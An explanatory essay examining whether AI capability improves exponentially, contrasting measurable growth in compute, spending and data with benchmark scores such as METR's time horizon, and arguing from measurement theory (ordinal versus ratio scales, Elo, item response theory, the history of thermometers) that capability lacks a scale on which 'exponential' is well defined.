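# Does AI capability improve exponentially? Inputs, benchmarks and the missing measure of intelligence

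## What the claim of exponential improvement says, and who makes it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do more each year, and researchers and journalists often describe the improvement as exponential. In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so that each doubling takes as long as the one before. The inputs to AI, which are computing power, money and data, have units, so anyone with the records can check whether they grow this way. But capability, meaning what an AI system can do, has no agreed unit, so whether it improves exponentially depends partly on the systems and partly on how people measure them.

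The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. Today these are mainly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare systems.

### The claim as people make it now

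The most quoted evidence comes from METR, a non-profit institute that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. They write that the time horizon of frontier models "has been growing exponentially from 2019–2025 on our tasks", doubling about every seven months. If the result carries over to real-world software work and the trend continues, AI systems would be able to automate many tasks that now take a person a month within five years.

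Retellings tend to drop the "if" and the "on our tasks". In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* described the finding as AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR warns against this kind of reading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which explains that a two-hour time horizon does not mean a system can do every intellectual task that a person could do in two hours.

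O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), researchers in economics and sustainability, project in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that by 2030 AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model, and 200 times more capable than GPT-5, its 2025 model. According to their supplement, they took METR's task lengths for 80 percent success and kept only the ten of 32 models whose names contain "gpt". They then divided each length by GPT-4's, fitted a straight line to the logarithms and extended the line to the end of 2030.

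So the 5,000-fold growth is in a length of time. A system that went from one-minute tasks to tasks 5,000 times as long would be doing about 83 hours of human work at a stretch, or two working weeks. That would be an enormous change, but calling it 5,000 times the capability assumes that a task twice as long takes twice the capability, which the method does not test. O'Neill and colleagues add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

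Their paper also contains a second measure, a framework that grades models across ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scores 27 percent on it and GPT-5 scores 57 percent, a little over double. The two projections for 2030, 5,000 times GPT-4 and 200 times GPT-5, imply that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4.

### Four shapes of growth

In ordinary speech, "exponential" often just means "fast". The table compares four quantities that all start at 1. The linear one gains 1 each period, and the exponential one doubles. The super-exponential one multiplies by 2, then by 3, then by 4 and so on, so its doubling time keeps shrinking and it eventually overtakes every exponential. The last is an S-curve, or logistic curve, with a ceiling of 20.

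| Period | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | 15.4 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 40,320 | 17.4 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 362,880 | 18.6 |

The S-curve hardly differs from the exponential at first. It grows fastest at its inflection point, here at a value of 10, and then levels off. Someone who saw only the first two or three rows, with a little error in each measurement, could not tell which column the numbers came from.

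### Kurzweil's argument from hardware

The claim is older than language models. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from the 20th century on a logarithmic axis. Exponential growth makes a straight line on such an axis, but his points curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

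Kurzweil explained it with a feedback loop. Let V be the power of computers per unit of cost and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build them. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. W then grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially. If spending on computation also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself increases, which produces the double exponential.

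Kurzweil expected exponential growth to continue through a series of technologies, each of which would eventually level off. He described Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as an S-curve that would flatten by 2019. He counted it as the fifth "paradigm" of computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and expected a sixth to replace it.

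He then compared computers with the human brain, which he estimated performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection). On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. He wrote that by the end of the century, nonbiological intelligence would be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence".

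Kurzweil's model, however, projects calculations per second. He called hardware necessary but not sufficient, and thought the most compelling way to get the software was to scan the brain and copy its design. That is a separate forecast, and the plot of 49 machines is not evidence for or against it. The language models that arrived two decades later were trained on text and did not rely on brain scans.

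### What the critics objected to

In 2016 and 2017, three well-known critics disputed the idea that machine intelligence was growing, or would grow, exponentially. They wrote before large language models, and their comments on the AI systems of the time are now out of date. Some of their conceptual points have held up better than others.

In the essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) asked what quantity was supposed to be growing. He objected that enthusiasts treat intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness in decibels, even though a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla can't be ranked on one scale. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is unintelligent in most other ways. Kelly saw intelligence as many kinds of cognition, each with its own scale, and concluded that "smarter than humans"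 has no clear meaning. He found "zero evidence" that intelligence was doubling at any regular interval, by any measure, and argued that only the inputs were growing exponentially.

Kelly also asked Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of exponential progress, for the evidence and printed his reply. Kurzweil answered that each new level of a brain-like hierarchy requires an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, "so we can expect to add levels linearly". He was describing linear growth in output from exponential growth in inputs.

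Kelly overreached when he stated that AI was "clearly not increasing exponentially now". If there is no metric for intelligence, nobody can show whether it is growing exponentially. His "no matter how you measure it" is also out of date, since METR's time horizon is a measure of performance that has doubled at fairly regular intervals. His point about dimensions has held up better. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends a similar view, that general intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that any reduction of this ability to one linear quantity is arbitrary.

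Kelly's larger target was the expectation of superhuman AI, and there Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, found the essay unconvincing. The two questions come apart, however. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and still rejected the exponential. He was writing about the "technological singularity", which he took to be the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. (The name promises more than that, he observed. A mathematical singularity is what happens to 1/(1 − t) as t approaches 1, where the value goes to infinity in a finite time. The exponential 2^t never does this.)

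Walsh doubted that improvements compound. He argued that speed alone is not enough, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Being good at a task is also different from being good at improving at it. Machine-learning systems had become much better at recognizing speech, but this had not improved the learning algorithms, which people still had to refine by hand. Returns may also diminish. If the first redesign adds half of a system's original intelligence, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, the system improves forever but never reaches double its starting level. Walsh added that even if AI systems improve exponentially, the problems they must solve to become more intelligent may get harder even faster.

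*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, judged these arguments "far from conclusive". It answered the dog argument by suggesting that a machine might also form better mental representations, and so think better as well as faster. There was less disagreement about diminishing returns. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a point-by-point reply to Walsh, includes a passage from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy which grants that the easy gains come first and that later ones are rarer and smaller. Walsh's halving series is only an illustration. A series in which every redesign adds 50 percent to the current level is just as easy to write down and grows without limit, so arithmetic alone cannot show which series AI resembles.

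In a September 2017 essay, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, warned against "exponentialism", the habit of assuming that a curve will stay exponential because it has been so far. Growth can hit a physical limit, customers can stop wanting more, or the process may never have been exponential. His best example comes from raising money for the laboratory, when he used to show sponsors how much music storage a $400 iPod had. It doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone that year had 256 and was more expensive. People stopped wanting more storage once a pocket device could hold their whole music library.

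Brooks argued that Moore's law had lasted because a transistor only has to register whether a charge is present, which it can still do after engineers repeatedly halve the number of electrons. He saw nothing comparable behind AI. Deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, had taken thirty years to develop, and he called its success "an isolated event".

That description looks weaker now, because progress on METR's tasks has come in steady doublings since 2019, which one wouldn't expect from a series of isolated events. Brooks (2026) reviews his own forecasts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He recalls saying that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and admits he had no idea that it would be language models. His warning about mechanism is harder to dismiss, because the iPod numbers also followed a perfectly regular pattern until the pattern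 ended.

### Three claims under one word

The dispute is easier to follow once one separates three statements that people make with the same sentence.

Someone who says that AI is growing exponentially may mean its inputs, which is the easiest version of the claim to check and the best supported. O'Neill and colleagues list twelve doubling times, and ten of them track resources, hardware or commercial activity, from the training compute of frontier models (5.3 months) to the number of industrial robots newly installed in China (37 months). The other two concern what models can do. One is METR's task length. The other is the size of the smallest model that scores above 60 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and it rests on five data points. The list can't show how common exponential growth is, because O'Neill and colleagues started with 298 series, kept the 158 that an exponential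 curve fitted tolerably well, and chose the twelve from those that passed a further check on data quality.

Or the speaker may mean that a particular score grows exponentially, which can be true of one benchmark and false of another. METR reports that an exponential fits its series, for models released up to March 2025, much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. A score with a ceiling of 100 percent cannot grow exponentially for long. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, used the word "exponential" eight times in an essay on AI progress and drew exponential curves through four benchmarks with such a ceiling. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* extended one of these curves, which ran through five results on GDPval, a test that compares models' work with that of human experts. The curve doubled every 237 days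 and would have passed 100 percent by about April 21. Mollick had conceded in an earlier social-media post that "technically" he meant logistic improvement, but the essay did not say so.

The third version is that intelligence itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil inferred this from inputs, while O'Neill and colleagues and the Coast FM report inferred it from a score. Both inferences need an extra premise. Inputs can keep doubling while the output rises by only the same amount each time, as in Kurzweil's own reply to Kelly. A score can also double without the ability behind it doubling, just as a two-hour task need not be twice as hard as a one-hour task.

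In discussing the third claim, Walsh explicitly assumed, for the sake of argument, that intelligence exists as a property, that people can measure and compare it, and that they measure it on "an appropriate and reasonable scale". Anyone testing the claim has to supply what he assumed. The test needs a defined quantity, so that two laboratories examining the same system measure the same thing. It needs a scale on which "twice as intelligent" means something, because, as Walsh pointed out, exponential growth becomes linear when measured in logarithms. It also needs data over a long enough period to distinguish the exponential column of the table from its neighbors, and five data points are rarely enough for that.

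## Why the answer depends on the measuring scale

Finding Walsh's "appropriate and reasonable scale" is an old problem in psychology. Psychologists have assigned numbers to mental abilities for more than a century and still disagree about what the numbers mean.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to find out whether anyone could measure human sensations, such as how loud a tone seems. Its 19 members debated for seven years without agreeing, mostly because they meant different things by "measurement". The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had helped devise the loudness scale they argued over, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) with a classification that researchers still use. It sorts scales by how one can change their numbers without losing information.

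On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Geologists rank minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but they could use the squares of those numbers, since harder minerals would still get higher numbers. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the values by a positive constant and adding another constant is permitted, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but squaring them would make equal steps unequal. On a ratio scale, such as length or duration, zero means none of the quantity, so ratios also have meaning, and the only permitted change is a change of unit.

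The ratio between two temperatures depends on where the scale puts its zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of that scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, they are at about 333 and 303, a difference of only about 10 percent.

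Claiming that a new model is better than the last requires an ordinal scale. Claiming that the gains are getting bigger requires an interval scale, and claiming that capability has doubled requires a ratio scale. Stevens listed intelligence scales among his examples of ordinal scales, though he added that they "try to approximate interval scales".

### What order alone cannot show

Suppose a laboratory releases one model a year and its models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a test. The scores lie on a straight line. Replacing each score s with 2^(s/10) gives 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which is exponential. Replacing it with 100 × (1 − 2^(−s/10)) gives 50, 75, 87.5, 93.8 and 96.9, which levels off below 100. All three series rank the five models in the same order.

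Rescaling the scores can turn any continuous, rising curve into any other over the same period. If the original curve is f(t) and the desired one is g(t), each score y is replaced by the value g had when f reached y, which gives h(y) = g(f⁻¹(y)). Because both curves rise, h is a monotone transformation, meaning that it keeps the scores in order but may stretch or shrink the gaps between them. If a test can only rank models, its results therefore fit linear, exponential and leveling growth equally well. Testing more models doesn't help, because the longer series can be rescaled in the same way.

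An interval scale is enough to reveal one kind of exponential, a constant plus an exponential term, a + b·e^(ct). Changing the unit by a factor p and moving the zero by q turns the formula into (pa + q) + pb·e^(ct), which has different constants but the same form and growth rate c. The curve is recognizable without knowing where zero is, because each gain over equal periods is larger than the one before by a fixed factor.

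If an oven reads 20, 21, 23, 27 and 35 degrees Celsius at one-minute intervals, its gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8 degrees. In Fahrenheit the gains are 1.8, 3.6, 7.2 and 14.4 degrees, so they double on either scale. But the percentage rise in the temperature itself depends on the scale. From first reading to last, it is 75 percent in Celsius, 40 percent in Fahrenheit and 5 percent in kelvins. Only the last figure has a physical meaning, because the Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero. Strictly exponential growth has no added constant, so showing that capability grows this way requires a scale with a true zero, and an explanation of what zero capability is.

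### One chess program, three curves

Chess has better measurements than most fields, but it has the same problem. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half.

The Bradley-Terry model gives the same predictions. It assigns each player a strength and sets the odds of one beating another equal to the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, apart from constants chosen to fit an older rating system. A player with a 200-point lead has 10^(200/400), or about 3.16, times the opponent's strength.

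Imagine a chess program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 200 Elo points a year.

| Year | Elo lead | Strength (opponent = 1) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 3.16 | 76% |
| 2 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 3 | 600 | 31.6 | 97% |
| 4 | 800 | 100 | 99% |

The rating rises in a straight line, while the strength grows exponentially, doubling about every seven months. The expected score follows an S-curve. These three years cover its upper half, so the gains shrink from 26 percentage points in the first year to 15 in the second and 6 in the third. A journalist who followed only that column might report that progress in chess was coming to an end. If the rating had climbed at the same rate before the start, the program would have scored 9 percent two years earlier and 24 percent one year earlier, with the gains still growing.

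Bradley-Terry strength looks like the best candidate for a real measure of chess ability, since it has a zero (a player who always loses) and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. But those ratios depend on the contest format as well as the players. If the two programs play best-of-three matches instead of single games, ignoring draws, the better one wins more reliably. Its odds after one, two and three years are about 5.9, 42 and 361 to 1, compared with 3.16, 10 and 31.6 to 1 in single games. The yearly growth factor, which was constant at 3.16 for single games, rises from 5.9 to 7.1 to 8.6 for matches, so the doubling time shrinks even though the program and its moves are exactly the same.

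### Ord on measures of intelligence

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the chess case to make a wider point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which studies what might happen if AI systems did more and more of the research that produces their successors. Models of this process need a variable for how intelligent a system is, and Ord finds two separate things missing.

One thing missing is an agreed ordering, as Kelly also found. Researchers who settled on a list of abilities would still have to decide how to weight them before they could rank two systems.

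The answer also depends on cardinal structure, the rule that assigns sizes and not just ranks. Ord thinks few people have noticed this. Everybody could agree on a complete ranking of AI systems and still disagree about the sizes of the gaps between them. Chess has an excellent ranking, but some papers plotted Elo ratings and therefore reported that chess programs improve "only" linearly. Ord concludes that overall AI progress could be exponential on one fairly natural scale and linear on another, or show increasing returns on one and diminishing returns on the other, and that there may be no fact about which scale is right.

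Ord also found that if a measure reaches infinity in a finite time, so does any measure "similar" to it. He calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, for example. If the quantity passes every finite level before some date, as Walsh's 1/(1 − t) does, its logarithm also passes every finite level before that date, though it grows more slowly.

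Whether growth is super-exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. In one of Ord's examples, a measure grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on. It roughly follows e^(0.05t²), which is super-exponential, but its logarithm is 0.05t², which every growing exponential eventually overtakes. Similarly, the double exponential that Kurzweil saw in computer hardware becomes an ordinary exponential if you plot its logarithm.

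The result is elegant but hard to use. Let f(A) be the speed at which a system at level A improves. The time needed to go from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over all the levels in between, so growth reaches infinity in finite time only if that integral is finite. Nearly all those levels are above that of any existing system, so, as Ord says, measurements over a limited period can't show whether the integral is finite unless one assumes a formula for f. He also expects that in reality some limit would stop growth before it reached infinity.

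Some pairs of measures behave very differently. If a machine becomes perfect on a certain day, the time it runs between failures becomes infinite, while the percentage of jobs it gets right only reaches 100. Ord compares this to the mathematical description of a black hole that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916, which contained an infinity at the black hole's edge. Physicists needed decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates. Ord thinks METR's time horizon could become infinite in the same way, which would only mean perfect reliability on METR's kinds of task.

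### From a score to what people care about

Getting from a benchmark score to "capability" takes two inferences, first from the score to the ability the test samples, and then from that ability to whatever made people interested in the test.

A translation system might get 40, then 60, then 80 percent of the sentences right on a test made from patient leaflets. If the sentences differ in difficulty, these equal gains in score may not reflect equal gains in ability. The second batch of newly correct sentences may have been much harder or much easier than the first. How useful a given score is also depends on the user. A hospital can't hand out leaflets with one wrong sentence in five, so it may see no benefit until the score passes 99 percent. A tourist who wants the gist might have had most of the benefit at 40 percent.

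Neither step has to be exact to rank systems. A system that scores higher on the leaflets is probably the better translator, and that is often good enough for a ranking. But to measure a growth rate, both steps must preserve the size of the gaps, which requires something close to a law of nature at each step. With exams, for example, nobody thinks that a student with 80 marks in history is twice as good a historian as a student with 40.

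In psychology, construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists usually check it by comparing different tests of the same ability to see whether the results are consistent, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a good statistical fit doesn't by itself establish what a questionnaire measures. These checks can help show whether a coding benchmark tracks coding ability or just familiarity with the benchmark. They are much less useful for showing whether equal differences in score reflect equal differences in ability. For example, Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry strengths always rank players in the same order, but when a player's Elo rating rises linearly, their Bradley-Terry strength rises exponentially.

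### Michell's challenge to psychometrics

The argument so far assumes that there is a true spacing for tests to distort. Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, doubts that anyone has shown this for mental abilities. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) argues that scientists have to show that an attribute is a quantity before they can build instruments to estimate how much of it there is. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) accuses psychometrics, the field that designs tests of abilities and personality, of building such instruments without ever trying to show that the attributes are quantities.

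A quantity, in Michell's sense, has levels that add up. For example, the longer of two lengths equals the shorter plus some third length. An attribute can be ordered without having this property, and Michell complains that psychologists often infer that an attribute is a quantity because it is ordered. He partly blames Stevens, who defined measurement so broadly, as the assignment of numerals according to rules, that psychologists could call almost any scoring system measurement without asking what it measured.

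His most interesting target is item response theory, a family of statistical models that jointly estimate test-takers' ability and problems' difficulty from test scores. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a person of ability s solves a problem of difficulty d with probability s/(s + d). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the problem as the opponent. Researchers who combine AI benchmarks into a single index use a closely related model.

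Michell finds a paradox in these models. In most sciences, cleaner observation makes measurement more precise, but here it would make measurement impossible. Suppose psychologists could remove all the accidents that affect a test, such as tiredness, distraction and lucky guesses. Each person would then solve every problem up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. The results would rank people and problems but would not show the distances between them. The same would happen in chess if the better player always won, because Elo ratings get their spacing from upsets.

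One reply is that the upsets are part of what is being measured. If a player's ability is a certain chance of finding the right move, then the chances are data rather than noise. This is a reasonable view of chess, but it doesn't show that intelligence has the same structure.

Michell describes what would count as evidence that ability is a quantity and not just an ordering. It has to come from comparing a more able person on a harder problem with a less able person on an easier one, because order alone doesn't settle who will do better. If ability and difficulty combine additively, these comparisons must obey certain rules, the best known of which is double cancellation. Suppose models A, B and C are in order of rising ability, and problems x, y and z are in order of falling difficulty. If B does at least as well on x as A does on y, and C does at least as well on y as B does on z, then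 C must do at least as well on x as A does on z. This follows because, if each performance is ability plus easiness, B and y cancel when the two assumptions are added. An attribute that is only ordered can break this rule. Even if ability passed such tests, Michell would prefer a theory that explains why one problem demands exactly twice the ability of another, which psychology doesn't have.

The main reply came from the psychologists Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), whose *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* answered an earlier version of the charge. They grant that it applies to older test theory, but argue that item response models make predictions and that researchers regularly reject a model that fits the data badly. In their view, these tests cover the assumption that ability is a quantity along with the model's other assumptions, and scientists can rarely test a hypothesis in isolation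 anyway. They add that the Rasch model is a probabilistic version of the additive structure that Michell asks for.

Michell replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that he had accused psychometricians, not their models. His 2008 paper makes a stronger argument, that test designers commonly start with a large pool of questions and discard those that fit the model badly, so a good final fit is partly a result of that selection. Borsboom and Mellenbergh's defense is strongest where researchers fix the questions in advance and keep them even if the model fits badly.

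AI researchers are better placed to try this than psychologists are. Borsboom and Mellenbergh mention that nobody can give a person the same test repeatedly as if for the first time. A language model that keeps no memory between attempts can take the same problem a thousand times, so researchers can estimate its chance of success directly and check rules like double cancellation against the observed frequencies. If the rules held, researchers would have a stronger basis for measuring success on those problems, but they would still have to justify the second step, from those problems to capability in general.

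### Temperature began without a sound scale

Optimists can point out that physics once had the same problem. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers each used their own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". The quotation appears in NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang.

Fixed points such as freezing and boiling water helped, but they didn't settle how to measure the temperatures between them. According to the NYU notes, when a mercury thermometer marked in this way reads 25, 50 and 75 degrees, an alcohol one reads 22, 44 and 70, and a water one reads 5, 26 and 57. So if a kettle warms from 0 to 100 by 25 degrees in each period on the mercury thermometer, it gains 5, 21, 31 and 43 degrees on the water thermometer. Someone with only the water thermometer would conclude that the heating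 was accelerating. Nobody could tell which liquid expanded evenly without already knowing the true temperature.

The Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature ought to be. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which John Dalton disputed in 1808. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault used a weaker test, which required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury in ordinary glass read 354 and mercury in a type of crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about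 0.3 degrees.

Regnault had used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers to make a small correction, so he was partly relying on the instrument he discredited. Chang calls this way of working "epistemic iteration". As The HPS Podcast summarizes it, researchers start from an imperfect position and use what they learn to correct it.

Benchmark designers could borrow Regnault's test by writing two sets of problems to the same recipe and checking whether models equally far apart on one set are equally far apart on the other. A mismatch would count against the scale more than a match would count in its favor, because two types of instrument could each be consistent and still disagree with each other. The physicist Ernst Mach went further and argued in 1896 that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people choose a standard.

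The history of thermometers is a good argument against the claim that capability can never have a proper scale, but it is less helpful for estimating a growth rate now. Thermometer makers had freezing and boiling water as fixed points, and physicists eventually developed an absolute scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid. AI researchers have no agreed fixed points and no theory that provides an absolute scale, and the chess program's three measures differ more than mercury and alcohol thermometers did.

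### Useful scales and narrower questions

A more practical reply is that a scale can be better than ordinal without being perfect. Stevens himself allowed that psychologists often get fruitful results when they break the rules and average ordinal scores. *On Measurement Scales*, a paper in the philosophy of measurement, argues that the division into ordinal and interval scales is too blunt to be a satisfactory guide. People often know something about the size of the gaps between scores. They may be confident that the step from 20 to 80 on a test is bigger than the step from 50 to 51, even if they can't say by how much.

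Partial knowledge of this kind can rule out some possibilities if the series is long enough. When a score doubles ten times, the last gain is 512 times the first. If the underlying ability rose in a straight line, the score must overstate the last gain 512-fold relative to the first. If we had independent reasons to think the distortion was at most tenfold, we could rule out the straight line.

But distortions of that size are not absurd. In 1860 the psychologist Gustav Fechner treated the smallest differences people can notice as equal steps of sensation, and found that sensation then rises with the logarithm of the stimulus. Each time the intensity of the stimulus is multiplied by a fixed factor, the sensation rises by one step. The conversion from Bradley-Terry strength to Elo is also logarithmic.

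We can't choose between such scales by how well they forecast, either. A straight line fitted to the chess program's expected scores in years 0, 1 and 2 predicts an impossible 113 percent for year 3, while a straight line through its Elo ratings gives the right answer, 97 percent, so Elo is better than percentages for this purpose. But an exponential through the Bradley-Terry strengths also gives 97 percent. The two fits make the same forecast, so no future game could show that the linear description was right and the exponential one wrong.

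The last reply is to ask specific questions instead of asking about capability in general. Many of them don't depend on the scale. The chess program first scores 90 percent against its opponent shortly before the end of year 2, whether one plots its rating, its strength or its results, because a monotone transformation never changes when a curve crosses a given level. The same is true of the date when a system first outperforms a particular expert or another system. Other questions are about quantities with a unit and a true zero, such as the cost in dollars of translating a leaflet or the number of errors per thousand sentences. These can double or halve in the ordinary sense, and people can check whether they do so at a regular pace.

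This is probably the best course for anyone making a decision. A hospital, for example, needs the error rate for leaflets, not a general growth rate of intelligence. But it gives up the original claim. Translation errors that halve every year and chess strength that doubles every seven months are both exponential trends, though averaging them into one rate for AI would again require someone to choose the weights.

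## Growth in inputs, and what it buys

The inputs to AI have units and true zeros, so their growth rates don't depend on a choice of scale. The table gives current growth rates, mostly from *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The last row is a best guess by Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Input | Unit | Growth per year | Doubling time | Basis |
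|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | operations | 5× | 5.2 months | estimates for each model |
| Cost of training | dollars | 3.5× | 6.6 months | estimates |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | operations per second | 2.5× | 9 months | sales estimates |
| Chip performance per dollar | bit-operations per second per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | specifications, prices and sales |
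| Algorithmic efficiency | training compute saved at a fixed level of capability | 10× (range 2× to 50×) | 3.6 months | statistical inference |

### Compute, chips and money

Developers often keep the training compute of their models secret, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 around its fivefold figure. Still, the estimate is of a physical quantity, the number of operations the chips carried out during training. The trend is also older than language models. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

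The current figures fit that explanation. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Together, they imply 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth comes from bigger budgets. If developers stopped raising their budgets while chips kept improving at the current rate, training compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

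Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, but AI depends on how much computing a dollar buys, the quantity Kurzweil plotted. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), estimates that this quantity has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, or around 37 billion-fold in total. Epoch AI finds nearly the same growth rate for AI chips since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent a year. It divides the combined peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them.

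The recent growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market, so a delay to one generation of chips could flatten the series again. The series also tracks theoretical performance, while performance in practice depends on memory, networking and software. However, a longer comparison points to the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, an increase of 49 percent a year.

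Spending on AI chips has grown faster than the chips have improved, but less steadily. In Epoch AI's sales data, quarterly spending rose from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, adjusted for inflation. Fourth-quarter spending was 2.5 times the previous year's in 2024 and 1.6 times in 2025. Individual developers' spending can still grow faster than the market's. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's grows threefold a year.

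Funding and chip supply both limit how long this growth can continue. According to a June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Any spending above that cash has to come from savings, loans or outside investors. Epoch AI also explains that the top laboratories' use of chips could grow faster than world supply because they used only part of it, which can't continue once they use most of it. With training compute growing fivefold a year and new chip capacity 2.5-fold, a training run of fixed length needs twice the share of the world's new chips each year. At that rate, a share of 2 percent would reach 100 percent in under six years.

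Developers have partly avoided this by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, which frontier models would reach around 2027. If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

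### Training data

Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens for each parameter, an adjustable number inside the model. The rule comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues of a model called Chinchilla. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) includes that study in a survey of similar work. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's estimate for the 2025 model Grok 4, would therefore suit a model with 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens of text.

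Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if both grow by the same factor, fivefold annual growth in compute requires about 2.2 (√5) times as much text each year. This figure is calculated from the rule, not from data on how much text developers used. Genewein and colleagues mention carefully filtered collections of about three trillion tokens and cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade.

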